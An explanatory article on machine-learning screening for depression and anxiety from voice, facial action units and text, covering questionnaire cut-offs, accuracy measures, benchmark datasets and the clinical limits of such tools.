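# Automated screening for depression and anxiety from speech, facial action units and text: accuracy, modality contributions and clinical limits

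## What the systems screen for and how they are scored

Automated screening for depression and anxiety uses machine-learning models to estimate, from a recording of someone talking, whether that person would test positive on a standard mental-health questionnaire or in a clinical interview. The recording can be a full interview or a short spoken answer. Software extracts up to three kinds of signal from it, called modalities: the sound of the voice, the movements of the face and the words. This work goes back to about 2012, according to *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, a survey by Song, Huo and colleagues (2025). The work builds on older clinical observations that depressed people tend to speak slowly and with long pauses, show fewer positive expressions and use "I" and "me" more often.

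The motive for automating screening is mostly practical. Depression affects an estimated 332 million people, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, give the usual reasons for automation: clinical interviews take time, their results vary with the rater, and patients in long-term care have to answer the same questions at every follow-up. Anxiety disorders are even more common and often go unnoticed. Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales*, cite estimates that between 8% and 21% of people have one in any 12-month period.

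Researchers train such a system on recordings of people whose questionnaire score or diagnosis they already know. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to these known values, called labels. The researchers then test the model on people whose recordings were not used in training. They compare its outputs with a reference standard, which is either a questionnaire score or a clinician's structured interview.

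### From a recording to a referral

SIGMA is a good example because Tang and colleagues describe each step of their system. The recordings show American adults talking with Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. Before the conversation, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question form about symptoms of depression.

To separate the speakers, a diarization program first works out who speaks when and divides the audio into turns. SIGMA treats the voice with the most total speaking time as the participant's and discards the rest. Tang and colleagues did not check these assignments by hand. This process leaves a median of 80 utterances per interview, each with its transcript.

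Each utterance then becomes three lists of numbers. A pretrained language model turns the words into an embedding, a list that represents their meaning. The program OpenSMILE measures the sound, and OpenFace measures head position, gaze direction and facial action units, which are numbered visible movements such as AU12 (pulling up the lip corners). SIGMA averages the sound and face measurements over the utterance, so the three lists cover the same seconds.

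A neural network processes the utterances in order and combines the three streams. For each of the eight PHQ-8 questions, it produces a probability for each of the four possible answers, which count 0 to 3 points. If the probabilities for "feeling tired" are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected score on that question is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3 points. The eight expected scores add up to an estimated total between 0 and 24. A total of 11.4, for example, is above the usual cut-off of 10, so the person screens positive.

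In a clinic, a positive result would lead to further assessment by a clinician, and any diagnosis or treatment would depend on the findings. The benchmark does not cover these steps. Tang and colleagues have not tested SIGMA prospectively or across clinical sites.

Many systems classify people without estimating a severity score. For example, in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each interview transcript "depressed" or "control". Such models apply a threshold to a probability instead of a questionnaire total, but the person screened still gets a yes-or-no result.

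### Screening, severity and diagnosis

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) describes medical screening as giving a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to people not yet identified as possibly depressed, then further assessing those who screen positive. This definition excludes people already in treatment. Health authorities disagree on whether to screen for depression. When the paper was written, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it, while its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee did not.

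Severity estimation produces a score that clinicians can use to follow a patient over months. Tracking change this way is harder than deciding whom to refer because it depends on getting small differences right. SIGMA's estimates bunch towards the middle of the scale. It overestimated scores for participants with true totals of 0 to 4 by 2.4 points on average, and underestimated scores for those with totals of 10 to 19 by about as much. Tang and colleagues therefore see screening as the nearer-term use.

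A diagnosis requires information that neither task supplies. According to *Associations Between Mental-Health Factors, Quality of Life, and Suicidal Ideation*, a study of older Koreans, a clinician has to establish not only the symptoms but also their combination and duration, how far they impair the person's life, and whether an exclusion or another disorder explains them. For anxiety, too, Guideline Central's *Anxiety Disorders in Adults* calls for a confirmatory diagnostic assessment after every positive screen. Tang and colleagues write that their own model "should not be interpreted as a diagnostic system".

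### The PHQ-9, PHQ-8 and GAD-7

The PHQ-9 is a self-report form with nine items, one for each symptom of major depression in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks as 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so totals range from 0 to 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study in US sleep centres, gives the customary severity bands as mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

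Eight of the PHQ-9's items cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and unusually slow or restless movement. The ninth concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. The PHQ-8 leaves it out, so its maximum score is 24, but the cut-off is still 10. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*, which drew on large US surveys, explains that the item was omitted because not all the interviewers had mental-health training. Another reason for the omission is that the item is a poor guide to suicide risk. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020) note in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* that most people who answer it positively are not suicidal.

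The PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9 item on thoughts of self-harm, which makes little difference to accuracy in detecting depression. Wu and colleagues found similar specificity for the two forms and at most a minimal loss of sensitivity with the PHQ-8. But a system whose only training labels are PHQ-8 totals has no training target for thoughts of self-harm, so a low score from it is not evidence that a person is safe.

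The GAD-7 similarly screens for anxiety. Its seven items, as *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder* lists them, are feeling nervous or on edge, being unable to stop worrying, worrying too much about different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. Each item is again scored from 0 to 3, giving a total of 0 to 21. The conventional cut-off is 10, but it does not suit every group. Among the pregnant women in the same study, 7 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity.

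### Measures of accuracy

Most measures for a yes-or-no screen come from a four-cell table. For example, in a group of 100 people, 20 might be cases by the reference standard, and a model might flag 28.

| | Case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a model screens 100 people, 20 of whom have the condition, and flags 28, of whom 16 have it. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags (16 of 20, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (68 of 80, or 0.85). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are cases (16 of 28, or 0.57). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are non-cases (68 of 72, or 0.94). PPV falls as the condition becomes rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

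Accuracy, the share of all 100 people whom the model classifies correctly, is 84% here. It is a weak measure when cases are few, since a model that flagged nobody would reach 80%. Macro-F1 guards against this by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes with equal weight. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, which for the cases are the PPV and sensitivity. Here F1 is 0.67 for the cases and 0.89 for the non-cases, so macro-F1 is 0.78, compared with 0.44 for the model that flagged nobody. Macro-F1 can still hide poor performance on one class. One of the transcript models of Watawana and colleagues had a macro-F1 of 0.68 on its test interviews, but its F1 was 0.82 for controls and only 0.54 for depressed participants.

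All of these figures change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. With 20 cases and 80 non-cases, there are 1,600 such pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the case scores higher. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

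A model with a high AUC can still screen poorly at the cut-off in use. SIGMA reached an AUC of 0.89 on its test set, averaged over five training runs, but at a cut-off total of 10 its sensitivity was 0.59 and its specificity 0.90. When Tang and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five runs, SIGMA missed 10 of the 21 participants who had screened positive on the questionnaire, including three who had scored between 16 and 19. It ranked the participants mostly correctly, but its predicted scores were bunched towards the middle, which put many of the higher scorers below the cut-off.

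Models that output a probability can also be scored on calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 people to whom it assigns a probability of 30% are cases. A model can rank every case above every non-case and still be badly calibrated.

Severity estimates need different measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and true scores, in questionnaire points. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance, so it gives more weight to large misses. SIGMA had an MAE of 3.30 and an RMSE of 4.13. Versions of SIGMA that predicted close to the average for everyone had an MAE of about 5.4 and an RMSE of about 6.4 on the same people. A model can therefore have a moderate error even if it has learned almost nothing about individuals.

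The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) exposes such a model, because it measures agreement in both rank and scale:

CCC = 2rst / (s² + t² + (m − n)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true scores, s and t are their standard deviations, and m and n are their means. If every prediction is the same, the CCC is zero. If a model always predicts exactly half the true score, in a group whose true scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 36/61, or 0.59, because the predictions are too low and too close together. SIGMA's CCC was 0.762, which Tang and colleagues report as the best published result on its dataset.

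### How well the questionnaires match clinical interviews

The questionnaires are themselves imperfect screens, as two large meta-analyses show. Negeri and colleagues pooled individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies that compared the PHQ-9 with a diagnostic interview. Aktürk and colleagues, in a Cochrane review, covered 48 studies of the GAD-7 and its two-item short form, with 19,228 people. The table shows the results at the usual cut-off of 10, or the nearest one available for the GAD-7.

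| Questionnaire and reference standard | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, semi-structured interview | 11,234 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| PHQ-9, fully structured interview | 17,167 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| PHQ-9, MINI | 16,102 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GAD-7, generalised anxiety disorder | 15,274 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GAD-7, any anxiety disorder | 10,245 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

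The three PHQ-9 rows differ because each compares the questionnaire with a different type of interview. In a semi-structured interview, a trained clinician follows a guide and uses judgement, much as in an ordinary diagnosis. Fully structured interviews are designed for lay interviewers and involve no clinical judgement. The MINI is a short, fully structured interview that is deliberately broad in whom it counts as depressed. Negeri and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivities to the many false diagnoses of depression that fully structured interviews and the MINI produce, which make the PHQ-9 appear to miss people who were not depressed. The first row is therefore the best guide to how the PHQ-9 compares with a clinician.

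The choice of cut-off matters as much as the choice of questionnaire. Measured against semi-structured interviews, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 5 detects 98% of people with major depression but correctly rules out only 53% of those without it. At a cut-off of 15, the figures are 52% and 96%. A cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose a cut-off that way, because a missed case and an unnecessary assessment are not equally harmful.

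The GAD-7 is weaker, particularly for anxiety disorders other than generalised anxiety disorder. In Aktürk and colleagues' illustration of 1,000 people, 120 of whom have generalised anxiety disorder, the questionnaire correctly flags 77, misses 43 and wrongly flags 79 people without the disorder. It misses slightly more than half of people with any anxiety disorder. *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2*, a validation in Latvian primary care, also reports lower accuracy for other anxiety disorders, with an AUC of 0.80 for generalised anxiety disorder, 0.72 for social phobia and 0.69 for agoraphobia. Aktürk and colleagues' pooled estimates are rough, because sensitivity for generalised anxiety disorder ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 between studies and only eight of the 48 studies were rated as having a low risk of bias.

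### What a model learns from self-report

Researchers usually train and test screening models on questionnaire totals, so the models learn to reproduce what people report about themselves. If someone understates their symptoms on the form, training penalises the model for scoring them higher, even if a clinician would have agreed with the higher score.

A model's errors add to those of its reference standard. The PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against a semi-structured interview. If the hypothetical model from the table of 100 people had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 against the PHQ-9, and its mistakes were unrelated to the questionnaire's, it would flag about 70% of people with major depression and clear about 75% of those without. Even a model that matched the PHQ-9 perfectly would reach only 0.85 on both measures.

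A model could in principle be more accurate than its labels, because random slips on a form tend to cancel out over many training examples and the voice or words may carry signs that the form missed. But a test against the same questionnaire would count every such improvement as an error, so only a comparison with clinical interviews could show it. Errors that many respondents share do not cancel out. The PHQ instructions ask how often a problem has *bothered* the respondent, and there is good evidence that many people instead report how often it occurred. Someone who oversleeps nearly every day and does not mind should answer 0 for oversleeping, but will answer 3 if they only count the days. That 3-point difference is almost as large as SIGMA's average error on the total score.

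Margarita Panayiotou and colleagues tested how people interpret the instructions on the Patient Health Questionnaire. HealthDay's *Misinterpretation of Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire Widespread* (2026) describes their two samples as 503 people from the general population and 349 with medium to high depression. Their preprint, *When "Bothered by" Means "Often"*, reports that only 21% of the first sample and 12% of the second had followed the instructions as written, based on participants' answers about how they had just filled in the form. In a randomised trial of 200 American adults with depression or anxiety, changing the emphasis in the instructions shifted scores on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, according to epocrates' summary, *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026).

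### The recordings researchers share

Recordings of people discussing their mental health are sensitive, so few collections are open to other researchers. Much of the field has relied on one set of related interviews, partly because of the AVEC challenges, a series of public competitions that has included depression since 2013.

DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews in North American English, split into 107 for training, 35 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 47 for testing. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, because a person in another room controlled Ellie, choosing from a fixed set of 191 prompts. The prompts include questions about sleep and daily life, sympathetic remarks and requests to say more. Each interview comes with a manual transcript and a PHQ-8 score.

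E-DAIC extends the collection to 275 interviews, officially split into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. Ellie is fully automatic in some sessions, including all those in the test set, where PHQ scores are also higher on average. Researchers receive the audio, transcripts and precomputed measurements of voice and face. Watawana and colleagues corrected several records whose depressed-or-not label contradicted the PHQ score.

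The E-DAIC participants answered online advertisements and flyers aimed at the general public and at veterans. The organisers did not select them by diagnosis, which suits a study of screening, but they also did not exclude people already in care, whom a real screening programme would leave out. Some participants tell Ellie that they are seeing a therapist, in excerpts printed by Watawana and colleagues. Including such people can affect the results. When Negeri and colleagues restricted the PHQ-9 data to people with no current diagnosis or treatment, specificity against semi-structured interviews rose from 0.85 to 0.89.

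Other collections appear regularly in the literature:

- ANDROIDS has spoken interviews with 116 Italians, 64 depressed and 52 controls. Its labels are clinicians' diagnoses, so a score on it does not measure the same thing as a score on E-DAIC.
- CMDC is a Chinese audio-visual collection, recorded in a set interview format.
- MODMA pairs speech with EEG, the electrical activity of the brain.
- D-Vlog consists of video blogs. Song and colleagues single it out as the one audio-visual set in their list without a set task or interview and without rigorous labels.

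*CARE* (Gimeno-Gómez, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, larger corpus that covers more illnesses. It contains 143.5 hours of video from 612 people, including people with depression, psychosis, Parkinson's disease and nine other conditions, and a control group. Many of the controls are carers or bereaved relatives, so a model trained to tell the groups apart could rely partly on what people talk about.

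## Speech: what is measured in the voice and how well it predicts

A digital voice recording is a series of air pressure readings from the microphone, usually 16,000 per second. A single reading carries almost no information, so software divides the recording into short overlapping windows and measures each one. In *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) used 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window they computed 16 measurements, including energy and pitch, plus the rate at which each was changing. A minute of speech becomes about 6,000 rows of 32 numbers. A neural network can process these rows in order, or researchers can summarise each measurement over the whole answer, for example by its mean and spread.

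### Hand-built features

Hand-built features are measurements that researchers define themselves. The table gives the main ones, following the definitions in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026).

| Feature | What it measures | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Vibrations of the vocal folds per second | High or low |
| Pitch variability | Spread of pitch over the answer | Monotonous if small |
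| Loudness and its variability | Volume, and how much it changes | Flat or subdued if small |
| Jitter | Difference in length between one vocal-fold vibration and the next | Shaky if large |
| Shimmer | Difference in strength between one vibration and the next | Crackly or hoarse if large |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Clear tone relative to noise | Breathy or raspy if small |
| MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) | Distribution of energy across frequencies, in a few numbers | Timbre |

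Jitter and shimmer measure very small irregularities. At a pitch of 200 vibrations per second, each vibration lasts 5 milliseconds. If neighbouring vibrations differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average, jitter is 1%.

Other features describe timing. A program first marks which parts of the recording contain speech, and Menne and colleagues counted any silence of at least 100 milliseconds as a pause. Albuquerque, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression*, define percentage pause time as:

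percentage pause time = 100 × total pause duration / (total speech duration + total pause duration)

Someone who is silent for 24 seconds of a one-minute answer has a percentage pause time of 40%. If they produce 144 syllables in the other 36 seconds, their articulation rate, which excludes pauses, is 4 syllables per second, and their speech rate, which includes pauses, is 2.4.

Standard feature sets make studies easier to compare. A common one is eGeMAPS, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set, which has 88 features covering pitch, loudness, voice quality, spectrum and timing. OpenSMILE, which SIGMA uses for audio, can compute these features.

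Even voice measures with standard definitions can give different results at different sites. Menne and colleagues compared 64 patients with major depression and 71 healthy controls at two German clinics, in Aachen and Oldenburg. When participants told a negative story, shimmer was higher in patients than in controls in Aachen (14.7% against 12.7%) but lower in Oldenburg (14.7% against 16.9%). The difference in jitter also reversed. Menne and colleagues attribute the reversals to recording conditions, since the clinics used different tablets. But a different tablet should have shifted the patients' shimmer values too, and these were almost identical at the two sites. Oldenburg contributed only 19 controls, who were on average 16 years older than those in Aachen, so chance or differences between the participants could also explain the reversal. A classifier trained on the Aachen recordings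 reached an AUC of only 0.63 on those from Oldenburg.

### Pretrained speech encoders

Many newer systems use a pretrained speech encoder, a neural network that has learned to represent speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. A widely used example is HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, *HuBERT*, 2021). In training, a clustering program first sorts short pieces of sound into groups of similar sounds. HuBERT's first layers turn each 20-millisecond frame of the waveform into a vector, or list of numbers (*Multi-resolution HuBERT*, 2023). The training program then hides some of these frames, and the remaining layers predict from the surrounding sound which group each hidden frame belongs to.

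The frames then have to become a prediction about a person. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, did this with WavLM, a similar encoder pretrained on 94,000 hours of English. They cut each interview into three-second chunks, each of which yields about 150 frames of 768 numbers, and averaged the frames:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_F) / F

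Here h₁ to h_F are the vectors for the F frames, and h̄ is the single vector that represents the chunk. A classifier labels each chunk as depressed or not, and the person is classified as depressed if at least half of their chunks are labelled depressed. Another option is to average the chunk vectors as well, which gives one vector per speaker. *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) describes this second method for a different illness.

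These vectors carry information about words as well as tone of voice. Information about which words are likely to come next helps a model predict a hidden sound, and Hsu and colleagues describe what HuBERT learns as "a combined acoustic and language model". A depression model that receives only audio can therefore still respond to what people say. Training on the shared recordings can encourage this, because wording differs between the groups. In almost 10,000 utterances from DAIC-WOZ, *DepFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found negative wording much more often in depressed participants' speech than in that of the others.

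Li and colleagues tried to isolate the sound of speech by training an encoder to predict severity while penalising it for retaining the speaker's identity or the content. The encoder had an AUC of 0.693, so some signal remained. Some of that signal may still come from wording, because the content penalty used only the most common sound unit in each utterance, which is a crude proxy for what the person said.

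The vectors also encode the speaker's identity. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply on speakers who were not in the training data.

### Why depression might change speech

According to *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features*, studies in the 1970s found that depressed patients paused longer than controls and that pause time rose with clinicians' ratings of severity. Another early study found that patients spoke faster after antidepressant treatment.

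The slowing has two main explanations. Depression can slow movement, including the movements that form speech sounds, and it can slow thinking, so that people take longer to find their words. Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues (2025), in *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults*, suggest that timing features can help separate the two. A low articulation rate points to a motor problem, and more pausing to a cognitive one. They found evidence of both in older adults. Menne and colleagues add that low arousal and poorer coordination of the larynx could make the voice quieter and its vibrations less regular.

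None of these mechanisms is specific to depression. Fatigue, anxiety and cognitive impairment can also change how someone speaks, so even a model that measures slowing perfectly could flag people who are not depressed.

### How the speaking task changes the signal

When everyone reads the same text aloud, differences between the recordings have to come from how people speak. In spontaneous speech, recordings also differ in word choice, planning pauses and answer length. These differences give a model more information but make its features harder to interpret.

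Menne and colleagues asked participants to describe a positive and a negative event from their lives, in about a minute each. In the negative stories, patients paused for a total of 47 seconds on average and controls for 17, but this difference seems to reflect mostly longer stories rather than slowing. Patients also talked for longer, 31 seconds against 12, and used more than twice as many words. Percentage pause time, calculated from these averages, is about 60% in both groups. Menne and colleagues do not list the share of the recording spent talking among the features that differed significantly.

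In daily life, by contrast, people with depression may speak less. Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues describe a study in which 58 older adults wore a microphone through the day, and those with depression spoke far less than the others. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, a systematic review, also links shorter speaking time to more severe depression. A model that has learned from prompted stories to treat long answers as a sign of depression could make serious errors on everyday conversation.

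Emotional questions may help detect depression, because depression affects how people respond to pleasant and unpleasant subjects. Tao and colleagues tested this on the MODMA recordings of 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of whom had depression. The participants read a fable aloud and answered 18 questions, six each on positive, neutral and negative subjects. Models that combined the reading with one type of answer had average F1 scores of 84.4% for positive questions, 82.1% for neutral ones and 85.0% for negative ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that the intensity of an emotion matters more than whether it is pleasant.

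I find no strong support for that in the numbers.

The differences are statistically significant across 50 training runs, which rules out random variation in training as the cause. But every run used the same 52 people, so other speakers might show a different pattern. Accuracy differs between negative and neutral questions by 2.5 percentage points, or about one person.

The method's designers developed it on Italian speech, and in the same experiment Tao and colleagues retrained it on Mandarin with similar success. The method can therefore work in two very different languages, but this doesn't show that a model trained on one will work on the other. Transferring a model between languages is harder, partly because Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, which can mask the pitch changes associated with depression. Linear classifiers that Pattanayak and colleagues trained on English identified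 none of the five depressed people in their Mandarin test set.

### Accuracy across 105 studies

The broadest estimate of accuracy comes from *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *JMIR Mental Health* of 105 studies published since 2013. Because most studies test several models, the meta-analysis pooled the highest and the lowest result from each study.

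| Measure | Pooled lowest (95% interval) | Pooled highest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |
| Sensitivity | 0.63 (0.58–0.68) | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| Specificity | 0.60 (0.55–0.66) | 0.83 (0.79–0.86) |
| Precision (PPV) | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) | 0.81 (0.77–0.84) |

The highest results are probably too optimistic, because choosing the best of several models after seeing the results favors models that did well by chance. A study's best sensitivity and best specificity can also come from different models, so the 0.84 and 0.83 are not the performance of a single screening tool. The lowest results include models too weak to deploy. In the studies that reported it, an average of 46% of participants were depressed. Precision would be lower in ordinary screening, where depression is less common.

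The studies' best accuracies ranged from 0.29 to 0.99. Maran and colleagues tested ten possible reasons for this variation, including the dataset, language, speaking task and sample size, but only the type of feature and the algorithm had a statistically significant effect. Deep neural networks generally did better than other algorithms, and naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, did worst. Features based on the Teager energy operator, which captures irregular airflow in the vocal tract, did best. The p-values for feature type and algorithm were both 0.04, which is weak evidence when ten factors are tested. Feature type has somewhat stronger support because it was also associated with specificity (p = 0.004), although only eight studies used Teager features.

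Maran and colleagues rated 50 of the 105 studies as having a high risk of bias in at least one area. Only 22% clearly included everyone they had enrolled in the analysis, and 74% gave too little information to show that feature collection was blind to who was depressed. Fifteen studies also analysed the words spoken, so the pooled figures do not reflect sound alone.

### Older adults

Depression is harder to detect from speech in older people because ageing can change the voice in similar ways. Older people tend to speak more slowly, pause more often and sound hoarser or breathier even when they are well. A model that compares them with younger speakers is therefore likely to flag too many of them as depressed.

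Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of older adults and found slower speech, longer and more variable pauses and lower intensity in those with depression. Findings on pitch were inconsistent, with some signs that it rises in women and falls in men. They report accuracies of 76% to 95% for the predictive studies, but much of this evidence is weak. One study had only four depressed participants, and three others drew on the same 319 people. At least two of those three combined speech with facial expression.

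Many studies also failed to control properly for cognitive impairment, which affects speech in ways similar to depression and often accompanies it in later life. When researchers tried to detect depression among people who all had Alzheimer's disease, accuracy was only 66%.

### Kintsugi's validation study

Kintsugi, a San Francisco company that has since closed, tested its voice tool on a much larger sample than most academic groups can collect. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (*Annals of Family Medicine*, 2025). Three of the five authors worked for the company.

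The tool was meant to help primary care doctors, but Mazur and colleagues recruited participants through social media, not clinics. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 online and answered the question "How was your day?" on their own devices, speaking for at least 25 seconds. After excluding ineligible people and invalid recordings, the study had 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada, with 10,442 used for training and 4,456 for validation. The reference standard was a self-reported PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, with no clinical interview.

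The tool gave a definite answer for 3,536 of the 4,456 people in the validation group. Among them, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. The other 920, about 20% of the group, scored in a middle band, and the tool recommended further evaluation.

Leaving out the uncertain cases makes the tool look more decisive than it would be in a clinic. The published figures imply that about 46% of the people who got a definite result from the tool were screen-positive on the PHQ-9. If the same proportion of the other 920 were screen-positive, and a clinic followed up all 920 along with everyone the tool flagged, sensitivity would rise to about 77% but specificity would fall to about 58%.

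Results also differed by sex. Sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men, while specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model needed more male voices, since men made up only 27% of the training group. But sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total for both sexes, which suggests that the tool separated cases from non-cases about equally well but gave men lower scores. Mazur and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that depression is less common among men, so an algorithm may learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of not being depressed. If men do score lower, a separate threshold for them might close much of the gap.

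Mazur and colleagues describe the tool as analysing a purely physiological signal, free of the biases of systems that interpret what people say. The accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because the recordings contain words as well as the voice, and people who are depressed may well describe their day differently.

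## Facial action units: how they are coded and what they add

Video lets a screening system measure facial movement as well as speech. Most systems that measure specific movements use action units, which come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed FACS in the 1970s so that trained observers could describe any expression without guessing the emotion behind it. FACS has 44 action units, according to *Facial expression analysis and machine learning for objective assessment of alcohol craving*, and one or more muscles produce each unit.

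These six come up most often in research on depression:

| Action unit | FACS name | Visible movement |
|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowerer | The brows move down and together, as in a frown |
| AU6 | Cheek raiser | The cheeks rise and the skin beside the eyes wrinkles |
| AU7 | Lid tightener | The eyelids tense and the eyes narrow |
| AU12 | Lip corner puller | The corners of the mouth move up and back, as in a smile |
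| AU14 | Dimpler | The corners of the mouth tighten inwards |
| AU15 | Lip corner depressor | The corners of the mouth move down |

Human coders work through a video frame by frame, noting which action units are present and how strong they are. This takes far too long for routine screening, so researchers use software trained on hand-coded videos.

### From video frames to features of a person

OpenFace 2.0 is a free, widely used program for coding action units. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A neural network finds the face in each frame, and a second model places landmarks at points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The program then measures the direction of edges in small patches of the image to pick up folds and wrinkles. Simple statistical models use these edges and the shape of the face to estimate whether each of 18 action units is present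 and to rate the intensity of 17 of them from 0 to 5. Py-Feat, another free toolkit, also relies on edge measurements but estimates only whether a unit is present.

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) replaced the older models with one neural network that handles several tasks at once. It no longer estimates intensity, so researchers who want to know how strongly someone smiled still need the older version.

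For each frame, OpenFace outputs a row of numbers that includes the time, head position, gaze direction and a confidence value for the face tracking (*Output Format*). Researchers use the confidence value to remove poorly tracked frames. Man, Au and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of suicidal ideation in major depressive disorder*, kept only frames with a confidence above 0.7. *Illness Severity in Psychotic Disorders Amplifies Anterior Insula's Sensitivity to Unreciprocated Smiles* excluded whole participants if the software failed to find their facial landmarks in more than 10% of frames.

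Filtering out poorly tracked video can introduce bias. Song and colleagues report that depressed people tilt their heads down and put their hands to their faces more often, and both make a face harder to track. A strict filter could therefore discard more video of depressed people than of others.

Suppose a camera takes ten frames per second, and OpenFace gives these values as someone starts to smile:

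| Frame | Confidence | AU12 intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 1.6 |

A hand covers part of the mouth in frame 4, so the 0.7 cut-off removes that frame. The other five intensities have a mean of 1.2, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a peak of 2.2. Including frame 4 would raise the mean to 1.65 and the peak to 3.9. The software calculates speed from the changes between neighbouring valid frames, which are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The average change is 0.6 points per tenth of a second, or 6 points per second.

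The same calculation over a whole interview gives the participant's features. A 16-minute interview at 30 frames per second has 28,800 frames, and different patterns of movement across them can have the same mean. Someone with a faint, constant AU12 of 0.2 has the same mean as someone who smiles at an intensity of 2 for a tenth of the time and doesn't smile otherwise. Researchers therefore add other statistics. *Beyond Questionnaires* (2025) used nine for the action units, including the median, range and skewness. Man and colleagues, whose participants recorded video diaries four times a day for a week, also measured how much each feature changed within a day.

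### Facial movement in depression

The most consistent finding is that people with depression smile less. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, links depression to fewer smiles and to weaker, less varied expressions. *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning*, which used camera glasses, also found less smiling and more neutral expressions in people with major depression. People with depression also tend to move their heads less.

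Smiling also varies among depressed people. *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony* compared patients with melancholic depression, a form in which people lose almost all pleasure, with other depressed patients as they watched a stand-up comedian. The melancholic group had less activity in six action units, including AU6, AU7, AU12 and AU14. In Man and colleagues' study of 99 patients with major depression, mean AU12 was 10.4% in the 38 who had suicidal thoughts and 17.3% in the others. Because the researchers extracted 36 facial features, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.03). The evidence is stronger that AU12 changed less within a day in the patients with suicidal thoughts (p = 0.002). Neither comparison shows how well smiling distinguishes depressed people from others.

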